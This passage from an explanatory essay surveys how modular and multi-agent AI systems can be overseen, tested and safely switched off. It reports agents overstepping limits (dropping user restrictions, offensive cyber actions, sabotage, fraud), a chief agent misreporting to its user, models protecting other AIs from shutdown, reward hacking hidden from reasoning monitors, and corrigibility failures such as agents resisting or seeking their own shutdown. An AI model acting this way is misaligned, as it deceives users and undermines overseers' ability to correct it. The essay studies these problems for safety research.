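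Agents can also lose information when they discuss a problem as equals. In another experiment by Anthropic, four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. All four knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

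The three agents rewriting the server software had conflicting instructions, and somebody with authority over all three had to choose a programming language. Restoring lost text would not have helped, because each agent had received its instructions in full. The overcautious verifier needs a new subgoal that accounts for the harm of a wrong rejection.

Engineers can test how much agents' behaviour depends on the model's dispositions by changing the model while keeping the instructions and roles the same. When Xu and colleagues replaced Sol workers with Nano workers under a Sol leader, the rate of unauthorised action rose from 1.0% to 24.9%. Such dispositions also appear in models working alone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud and mislabelled data as autonomous agents. Some models also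 protect other AI systems from being switched off, which could matter if one subagent has to report on another.

These causes can combine. The mixed team of Sol and Nano did so badly because the leader dropped restrictions and the workers did not restrain themselves without them. Fixing either fault would have prevented many of the violations, so engineers who find one cause should not assume it is the only one.

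### Simulations and plain mistakes

Nearly all these results come from invented situations, which may exaggerate the problem. A model may be more likely to send the record if it detects signs that the clinic, school and pupil are fictional, since sending it would then do little harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues designed their software tasks so that no solution could get the best possible result on both business and ethics. The scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how often a working team would behave badly.

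But realism does not always make agents more careful. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. That case involved a single agent, so it is evidence about the model's disposition, not delegation. The deleted home directory, the deleted jobs at Anthropic and the break-in at Hugging Face were also real incidents, but they are too few to establish a rate.

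Some of the failures are due to incompetence, such as a supervisor forwarding an empty message. Shen, Zhu and colleagues also found that agents running on GPT-5-Mini often could not format their emails correctly. Anthropic's risk report excludes honest mistakes from its definition of misalignment. Mowshowitz relays an objection from Nate Soares that an AI system that isn't misaligned may still create misaligned subagents by setting them up carelessly.

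The distinction doesn't matter to the family whose child's record has left the clinic, but it helps predict whether the problem will go away, since better models should make fewer blunders. The evidence so far is mixed. Opus 4.5 almost closed the gap between teams and single agents in two of three settings. But Sol, the model that completed the most office tasks when working alone, was also by far the most likely to drop the user's restriction when it led a team.

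## How can the top level oversee its learned parts?

In the clinic test, the chief agent told the user that nothing had gone to the school, although two of the agent's workers had sent the record there. A planner needs a more reliable way to find out what its parts do. The obvious way is to test each part before use and keep only those that behave well.

### Why testing is not enough

Demski and Garrabrant show the limits of testing with a simple problem in which a program should only ever output 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Someone who could read the code might quickly determine whether it ever outputs 0. But machine learning produces programs that are hard to analyse, so Demski and Garrabrant assume that the tester can only run the program and count the 1s.

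Let W be the time a program takes to output its first 0. Some programs of length L never output one. Among the rest, one program holds out the longest, and BB(L) is the time it takes:

BB(L) = the largest finite W among programs of length L

If a program of length L has output only 1 so far, a tester can't rule out a later 0 until they have watched it for longer than BB(L).

BB is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Mathematicians have worked out some values for Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers. The longest run that eventually stops takes 6 steps for machines with two internal states, 21 with three, 107 with four and 47,176,870 with five. With six states, the number is too long to write out in digits.

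Demski and Garrabrant also consider the average program. Even if only one program of length L were hard to test, the average waiting time would be about BB(L) / exp(L), which still grows faster than any computable function. Restricting the search to fast programs doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can wait far longer before it fails.

This argument concerns certainty about arbitrary programs, so it implies less about real networks than it may seem to. A real part runs on a computer with a fixed memory of m bits. If its input stays the same, it must start repeating itself within 2ᵐ steps, so the necessary test is finite. But with only 300 bits, 2ᵐ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Training also doesn't pick programs at random, and the argument includes no estimate of how often training would produce one that behaves well for years and then fails.

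Testing is still good at finding ordinary faults. If a robot carries tea on 1,000 trips without a spill, and the risk is the same on every trip, its owner can be 95% confident that it spills on fewer than 0.3% of trips. The calculation fails if later trips differ from the tested ones, for example because a toddler has moved in. It also fails for a deceptively aligned part, which behaves well because it is in training.

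Designers could try to catch such a part by repeatedly simulating the end of training, so that it cannot distinguish a simulation from real use. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work poorly. Machine learning usually aims for good average performance, but a deceptive part could fail only once, when failure would do the most damage. Designers also can't train the part to be especially careful at critical moments, because this approach depends on the part not recognising those moments.

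### When the part has more information than its judge

The Busy Beaver argument assumes that nobody can read a part's code. If an overseer can use more than the part's outputs, the argument no longer applies, but the overseer then has to make sense of the extra information.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a version of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. Suppose a house-building planner asks one of its learned parts to design an original stair carpet pattern, and the part copies one of the millions of photographs it trained on. Even a planner that is more capable than the part in every way may reward the copy, because detecting it would require searching through all the photographs, which is much harder than copying one.

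The missing fact, which photograph the part used, is somewhere in the part's computation. A well-informed overseer could see and interpret that computation. Most planners see much less, and an orchestrator may see only a subagent's short report.

### Splitting work into steps small enough to check

One way to help the overseer is to make each judgement so small that little information is missing. This is the idea behind iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Training repeats the following cycle:

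1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of a model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Training adjusts the model to give the combined answer by itself.
4. The improved model answers the smaller questions in the next round, so the person can take on harder ones.

For example, to judge whether a staircase is safe for the grandmother, the person might ask about the height of each step, the handrail and the lighting. Each answer is fairly easy to check, and nobody has to judge the whole design at once.

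The number of answers grows quickly, however. If every question splits into ten, four rounds of splitting produce a tree of 11,111 questions. Suppose the model answers each correctly 99.99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The final answer would then be right only about 33% of the time. Asking several copies the same question can catch random errors, but not a mistake that all the copies share.

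The person also has to know how to split the question. For example, someone who asks only whether each step of a staircase is low enough could miss that the whole flight is too steep. Splitting can also lose information. In the MASDRIFT tests, supervisors restated a task without the user's restriction.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the person at the top has to avoid creating dangerous computations. Thousands of copies of a model provide a lot of computing power, and the person could easily use it for a brute-force search through possible answers. Such a search may find an answer that only looks good, which is the problem splitting the work was supposed to solve.

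### Overriding a learned controller

Engineers who build aircraft and robots often avoid judging a learned controller at all. They let it act until danger is close and then override it, an arrangement called run-time assurance. The system has a learned controller, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that applies a switching rule:

- If the backup could still keep the system safe after the learned controller's next action, allow that action.
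- Otherwise, switch to the backup now.

Suppose a tea-carrying robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second, and its backup controller only brakes. At top speed the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the robot can travel up to 0.1 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking whenever the nearest person is less than 0.6 metres ahead.

The engineers have to verify only the monitor and the brakes. The learned controller can be as large and unreadable as they like, so the Busy Beaver argument doesn't matter here. But the 0.6-metre distance is safe only if the person stands still. If a toddler walks towards the robot at half a metre per second, the robot has to start braking 1.15 metres away.

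Sudden braking is also bad for the tea. A control barrier function slows the robot gradually instead. Engineers choose a number b(s) that is zero or more in every safe state s and negative in every unsafe one. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, write the condition that an action a must meet as

L_f b(s) + L_g b(s) a + α(b(s)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which b changes when the robot takes the action. The first, L_f b(s), is the change that would happen without the action, for instance because the robot is already rolling, and the second, L_g b(s) a, is the change the action causes. The function α is zero when b is zero and increases with b. The condition therefore lets b fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge of the safe region.

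For the tea robot, b could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. If the controller sets the robot's speed directly and α(b) is b, the robot may approach a person 2.5 metres away at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is half a metre per second, and at half a metre it is zero. A safety filter applies this rule by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the learned controller proposed. If the controller sets the motor's force instead of the robot's speed, engineers need a more complicated version of the condition, because force affects distance only indirectly.

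Ahmad and colleagues built barrier conditions into the skills of a hierarchical learner. A high-level policy chose skills for simulated cars, and each skill worked out its actions by solving a small optimisation problem with the barrier conditions as constraints. Training could adjust how a skill drove, but every action still had to meet the conditions. The share of cars that reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road was:

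| Road layout | Best rival method | Skills with barriers | Skills with barriers, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 94% |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% |

The rival methods treated crashes as penalties in the reward. In the bottleneck, making the penalties five or ten times larger did not bring any rival above 75%, which supports using constraints for limits that matter. When the researchers replaced the high-level policy with random choices (last column), most cars still arrived, so the barriers partly compensated for a bad planner.

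Ahmad and colleagues prove that a car stays safe if it starts in a safe state and the conditions hold at every moment. The proof assumes an accurate model of how the car moves, but the experiments used an approximate one. When the researchers narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, the success rate at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%. Some cars got stuck and ran out of time, and others hit the edge of the road.

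The conditions can also be impossible to meet. A child who runs out from behind a door may already be too close, and a robot with people approaching from both sides may have no permitted action left. The engineers need a further rule for what the robot should do in such cases.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) separates limits that apply to a whole run, such as a limit on total cost, from limits that apply at every step. The four-legged robot in the maze had the first kind of limit, and barrier conditions are the second kind.

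Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also point out that engineers can write some limits as formulas, while others need a learned function to estimate whether a situation is acceptable. The tea robot's limit looks like one that engineers could write as a formula, but even a perfectly verified filter depends on a learned perception module to find the child.

### Tracing an action back to the request

Before a language-model agent sends an email or moves money, an overseer can check whether the action follows from what the user asked for. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents a system that does this, called ProvenanceGuard. It is named after provenance analysis, which traces where data came from and how it has changed.

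ProvenanceGuard pauses the agent before any action that would change something outside it, such as sending a payment, and uses a language model to make up to three checks:

1. Does the tool fit the task? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
2. Does each value have a source? An amount of $300 fails because nothing in the request or the earlier steps supports it. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
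3. Is this the only reasonable reading? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, decline it or ask. Since the context doesn't settle the matter, the agent has to ask.

If an action fails any check, the system blocks it and can ask the user to confirm or clarify. The third check hides the agent's proposed action from the language model, which might otherwise invent a justification for it.

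She and her colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. In one, they asked a language model directly whether the action was misaligned, and in the other, they put all the provenance rules into a single question. They tested each method with 11 language models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The runs from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involved vague requests, while those from WorkBench contained a wider mix of mistakes.

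| | Direct question | One question with the rules | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Separating the checks helped most with vague requests. On WorkBench, however, two of the stronger models did better with the direct question: GPT-5 missed 2.3% of misaligned runs with the direct question and 7.4% with separate checks. The small increase in unnecessary interruptions on Agent-SafetyBench was not statistically significant, but the test included only 34 aligned runs, too few to rule out a real one.

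The separate checks cost about 1.1 cents per run, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct question. The interruptions may be a bigger burden. The WorkBench runs averaged only about two steps. At a rate of 13%, an office that gave its agents 200 such tasks a day would face 26 interruptions to work that was going well. People who have to approve that many harmless actions may stop reading them carefully.

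ProvenanceGuard also does not check text that the agent is supposed to write itself. It can check who will receive an email, but not whether the message reveals a pupil's medical history. It compares each action with the subtask in the agent's own plan, so if the plan has already departed from the user's request, every step may pass. She and colleagues considered having the system make its own plan, but this would be slower, and the new plan could also be wrong.

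This weakness matters more when the agent is a subagent. If the orchestrator's brief omits the user's instruction not to contact the school, the subagent's decision to send the record may still trace back fully to the brief. The check has to start from the user's own words, as the more successful defence in the MASDRIFT tests did.

A complete check would need more information. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, list what an overseer would have to establish: which inputs led to the action, where those inputs came from, what objective the agent is pursuing, and whether information is going only where it is allowed to go. The same command to delete a file may be routine cleanup or serious damage, depending on who gave the instruction and why. None of this is written down in a neural network, so the overseer has to infer it. Siu and colleagues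 present their definitions as an ideal that real checks can only approximate.

### Reading the part's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can give an overseer some information that is missing from the outputs. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it is copying a carpet pattern from a photograph, a monitor can catch the copy without searching millions of photographs.

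*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by Yoshua Bengio, recommends monitoring models' chains of thought alongside other safety methods. It also warns that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, and that developers could lose the ability to do it because of how they train their models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning.

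An accident at Google shows how training can spoil this evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

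- Words and phrases about reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. Suppose it produced 100 hacks early in the run, and that number then rose by 26%, as the features associated with hacks did. The hacks it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

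In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which may have happened simply because hacks earned rewards.

The result is an example of Goodhart's law. A model's mentions of shortcuts were a useful sign that it was taking them until training began to reduce the mentions. Google therefore does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A planner that retrained a part whenever a monitor flagged the part's reasoning as suspicious could cause the same problem. Using the warning to find and fix the cause, such as a grader that accepts shortcuts, would be safer.

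Reasoning can also become less informative without any such mistake. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. The test did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody could have taken the result into account.

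An overseer can also look at the numbers inside the network. Researchers used this approach to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and found misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. Such methods work even for a part that writes nothing, such as a gripping skill. But they reveal only some of what the network represents, and if training optimises against a monitor's readings, the signs it detects could disappear, just as Google's model stopped mentioning hacking.

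### Who oversees the planner?

If the planner is itself a trained network, all the doubts about its parts apply to it too. A language-model orchestrator can misread a request, and so can a second orchestrator placed above it as a check. Adding another layer of the same kind doesn't remove these doubts, and in the MASDRIFT tests each extra layer of supervisors made unauthorised actions more common.

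Checks that do not go through the planner are helpful. The barrier conditions on the simulated cars applied regardless of which skill the high-level policy chose, and a program that compares tool calls with the user's original request works even if none of the supervisors retained the restriction. These checks can be simple enough for people to verify, but they cover only what somebody wrote down. They cannot determine whether the family wanted this house, even if they can stop a robot from hitting a child.

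Judging the plan as a whole takes a person or another capable model. A second model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad plans will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they learned from the same data and miss the same plans.

Iterated amplification puts a person at the top, and Drexler's services leave the strategic choices to people. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez think every real application of reinforcement learning must have some means of human intervention, but they don't think this alone makes a system safe. A person can intervene only after noticing that something is wrong.

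## What would make a subsystem safe to switch off?

The most direct response to a known problem is to switch off the part responsible. Installing a switch is easy, but it is harder to build a system that has no reason to disable the switch, talk people out of using it or build another part without one. In a modular system, the planner matters as much as the part, because if the planner needs that part to reach its objective, stopping the part hinders the planner.

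### Five conditions for a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what a corrigible agent has to do. It tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

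To study this in miniature, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. Its designers have written one scoring rule for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and they want to combine the two into a rule that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
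4. It has reason to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

None of the rules they tried met all five requirements. They also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown would still gain by finding a way to influence people that the penalties didn't cover. Even if it found none, the designers would have built a system that was looking for ways to harm them.

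### Compensating the planner

Suppose a house-building planner expects a score of 10 if its crane keeps running and 4 if people stop it. Stopping the crane would lower the planner's score by 6, so it has a reason to keep people away from the stop button. If the designers raise the score for a stopped crane to 12, the planner scores 2 more when the crane is stopped, and might swing it dangerously to alarm people into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems can occur, depending on whether the reward for shutting down is too low or too high.

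Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, sets the reward exactly in between. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a compensation of

f(a) = E[normal score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

where a is the action the agent took beforehand. The planner with the crane gets 10 − 4 = 6, so it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. The compensation also adjusts to events. If a new contract raises the normal score to 15, it rises to 11.

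With this rule, the planner will not give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press or to keep the button working. Suppose the planner is writing the crane's software, and making the crane obey the button takes extra work that lowers the planner's normal score by 0.1. The planner would skip that work, even though the shutdown score would be −100 if the crane kept swinging after a press.

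| Crane software | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The planner chooses the crane that ignores the shutdown button. It makes this choice however dangerous the crane is, because the compensation grows to cover the danger. Soares and colleagues prove the general result and illustrate it with heavy machinery on a building site, where an agent of this kind will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stoppable.

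Soares and colleagues also found that the agent can have a reason to get its own button pressed, because before the press it acts as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected score of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Similarly, a house-building agent could arrange for its button to be pressed whenever a survey found bad ground. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this. They expect the problem with sub-agents to be harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself.

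### Sub-agents that nobody can stop

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) used a simulated car factory to test whether an agent would stop resisting a change to its objective if it were compensated for the score it would lose. In each period, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Each petrol car scores 2 and each electric car scores 1, until people press a button that changes the petrol score to −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbied for a later press when it wasn't compensated, but stopped lobbying when it was.

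The agent could then build a second assembly line that made only petrol cars and had its own sub-agent. It could choose a sub-agent that stopped on command or one that could not be stopped, at the same price. The agent without compensation chose the stoppable one, because petrol cars would count against it after the button press. The compensated agent was indifferent between the two, so the compensation that stopped it from lobbying had also removed its reason to keep the second line under control.

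Holtman added a large penalty that applies whenever the agent could not shut down reasonably well. With the penalty, the agent chose the stoppable line. It also gave up one car to protect its equipment for making electric cars, which it would need only after the button press. Holtman's sixth condition is that a corrigible agent must maintain the sensors and equipment that shutdown requires.

The penalty covers only what the shutdown score measures. The score counts only finished cars, so a sub-agent that makes petrol engines can run forever without affecting it. Designers could penalise any unstoppable sub-agent that the agent has created, but they would have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes. Holtman imagines that the agent starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent will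 probably end the subsidy. It is less clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must prevent the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests drawing the boundary at what the agent owns, and defining "stopped" by physical measures such as how much the agent's property moves.

Software has similar borderline cases. If a coding subagent schedules a program to run every night, switching off the subagent does not stop the nightly runs.

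Holtman concludes that his design meets all six conditions. For sub-agents with narrow subgoals, this conclusion depends on his assumption that a capable agent will want to be able to stop and redirect them, because it can't be sure which subgoals it will need later. The assumption is plausible, but it only gives the planner a reason to keep its own control over the crane, not to let people stop the crane when the planner wants it to keep going.

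### Asking before acting

A system might also accept being stopped because it isn't sure that its plan is good. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to maximise what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. In the version reviewed by *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance determines the action's value, which only the person knows.

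Suppose a robot could widen a stairwell by knocking down a wall. It believes there is a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the family and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, because the wall might hold up the roof. The owner knows which is true. The robot's options are worth:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Ask the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is best because the owner will stop the robot only in the bad case. Even if the robot is 95% sure the wall can be removed, it has a reason to leave its off switch working, because asking is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than the other options if the person always decides correctly. But the advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain and disappears when it has no doubt.

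People do not always decide correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the chance that the person allows the action, and E[π′] measures how much that chance rises, on average, as the action gets better. P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. In the toddler example, the car is nearly certain what to do, so σ² is small. The toddler's choices also depend little on whether the car is driving well, so E[π′] is close to zero.

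Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of options. In the game, the robot has no other way to learn about the action's value. A robot that could find out for itself might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide whether to act.

### When a flawed planner gives the orders

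In a modular system, the planner usually controls the other subsystems. Suppose the subsystem that knocks down walls needs approval from a planner whose objective doesn't include roofs. Of the demolitions it proposes, 60% are good, with a value of 10 each, and 40% are harmful, with a value of −20 each. If the planner approves 90% of the good demolitions and a share q of the harmful ones, the expected value per proposal is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × q × 20 = 5.4 − 8q.

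| Harmful demolitions the planner approves | Value of asking the planner |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| 20% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | −1.8 |

If the planner approves more than about two thirds of the harmful demolitions, the family would be better off if the part switched itself off. Suppose the part is 95% sure that the wall can be removed safely, and the planner approves 90% of demolitions whether or not they are harmful. Asking is then worth 7.65 and acting without permission is worth 8.5, so a part that served the family would have a reason to act without asking the planner.

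More likely, training has taught the part to serve the planner's objective, which gives it a reason to let the planner stop it, but not necessarily to let the family do so. Suppose a family member presses the stop button because the new stairs are too steep, and the planner's objective does not mention steepness. The part learns nothing from the press about how well it is serving that objective. Like the car with the toddler, it is dealing with someone whose decisions have little to do with its goal. Engineers could connect every part's switch directly to people, but the argument from uncertainty works only if the part is also trying to find out what people want.

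### Learning without avoiding the button

If people interrupt a subsystem while it is learning by trial and error, and the interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid them. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) gives the example of an agent that learns to disable its red button. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns, which is the behaviour that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

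Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from the reward r it brings and the value of the situation s′ that follows:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best action available in s′).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes in s′).

Suppose a tea-carrying robot passes through a hallway where a resident stops it half the time. Carrying on from the hallway is worth 10, and standing still there is worth 2, because the tea gets cold. With no discount, Sarsa learns that entering the hallway is worth (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. If a detour through the winter garden is worth 8, the robot starts taking the detour, where nobody can stop it. Q-learning still values the hallway at 10 because, as Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, it assumes the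 agent will always take the best action, which here is carrying on. Engineers can fix Sarsa by having it update as if the interruption had not happened.

The result covers only agents that cannot inspect or rewrite themselves. Arbital also points out that the result concerns whether an agent will try to stop someone from pressing the button, not whether the agent will keep the button working.

A safely interruptible robot also doesn't learn what people want from being stopped. If the resident keeps stopping it because a toddler plays in the hallway, it will keep returning to the hallway. A robot in the off-switch game would treat each stop as evidence about what people want. Engineers who use safe interruptibility therefore need another way to teach the robot about the toddler, such as changing its reward.

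### When several parts learn together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows how one learner can undermine another's off switch. In its example, two self-driving cars learn to go fast without getting too close together. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is very close behind, because he is afraid of a crash. Bob never takes over. His car learns that following closely keeps both cars moving fast, which outweighs the small penalty for being too close. Adam's brakes still work, but he is too afraid to use them, even when there is snow on the road.

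Giving each car a learner that is safely interruptible on its own does not prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a definition that applies to several learners at once. It requires each learner to keep exploring every option, and requires its updates not to depend on how often people interrupt anyone. They find that the answer depends on what each learner can observe:

| Type of learner | Safely interruptible together? |
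|---|---|
| Sees everyone's actions and learns the value of each combination | Yes, with a suitable rule such as Q-learning |
| Uses Q-learning but sees only its own actions | No |
| Sees only its own actions, but gets a signal when anyone is interrupted and ignores those steps | Yes, with a suitable rule |

The second kind fails even in a simple game in which two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. If an operator keeps forcing one of them to choose 1, the other learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a point, but it can't detect that the operator is the reason.

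Learning about every combination of actions quickly becomes impractical. If a system has ten parts with five actions each, there are almost 10 million combinations to learn about in each situation, while a part that sees only its own actions has five. Using the signal leaves each part with less to learn, but engineers have to be careful about which steps the learners ignore. If people always interrupt a robot just after it spills tea, and it ignores those steps, it will learn that it never spills any. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that interruptions do not depend on how a step turns out. It covers only learners that store their estimates in a table, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work.

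### Does a capable agent have to resist?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. In the case of the planner and its crane, these might give a 50%, 10% or 90% chance of a press. If the crane is worth 10 running and 4 stopped, and there is no compensation, the options are worth:

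- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- Make a press less likely: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- Make a press more likely: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

Thornley proves that an agent with a preference between being stopped and not being stopped will reliably try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it judges tampering with the button only by the results.

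In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this does not show that it would be hard to stop an AI system before it caused an existential catastrophe. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent could treat a request to stop as evidence that people have noticed a danger. If a request makes the planner believe there is a 30% chance that running the crane will be worth −20, running it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is less than the 4 it gets for stopping. An agent that respects people's wishes would also prefer not to tamper with the button after they had asked it to stop, contrary to the theorem's last assumption.

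Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have led to the best behaviour in training. There are usually many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, so few of these goals would favour shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad replies that trained systems learn general lessons; for example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

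These objections are more convincing for some subsystems than for others. A language-model subagent can understand a request and the reasons for it. A controller that has learned only from rewards may not understand requests at all, although a simple controller probably can't resist them. Thorstad also sets aside the requirement to preserve people's control as a system changes, so the paper does not address a planner that builds a crane that people cannot stop.

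Thornley's own solution is to build agents that have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, but prefer better results within any length of time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents like this on a grid where they collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

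Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 101, an ordinary agent will lengthen the game and collect 101 coins, while a perfectly neutral one will average 51. The tax might be lower for a part of a larger system, since the planner could decide how long the part should run. But the planner would then have a motive to keep the part running, which is the same motive the designers had removed from the part.

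### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI system a reason to seek shutdown, which Soares and colleagues tried to avoid. The system's primary goal would be to be switched off, and its secondary goal to do useful work. While it isn't capable enough to reach the off switch, the best it can do is work, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it reaches the switch and turns itself off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes a similar idea and describes it as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

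In Conitzer's design, the system starts in a weak inner sandbox within a much stronger outer one, and the off switch is between the two. Any ability that would worry the designers should be enough to open the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a website that opens it when the system visits, so that a system with unrestricted web access can reach the switch. To guard against manipulation, they could let the system open it by solving puzzles about what other people think, chosen to be easier than manipulating a real person.

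Conitzer describes many ways this could go wrong:

- The system might shut itself down in a destructive way, in the extreme case by blowing up the world.
- It might first start other AI systems to make sure that it stayed off.
- It might delay its shutdown while it made large changes to the world to ensure success.
- It might waste its time looking for a way out instead of working.
- People might come to depend on a system that one day finds the switch.
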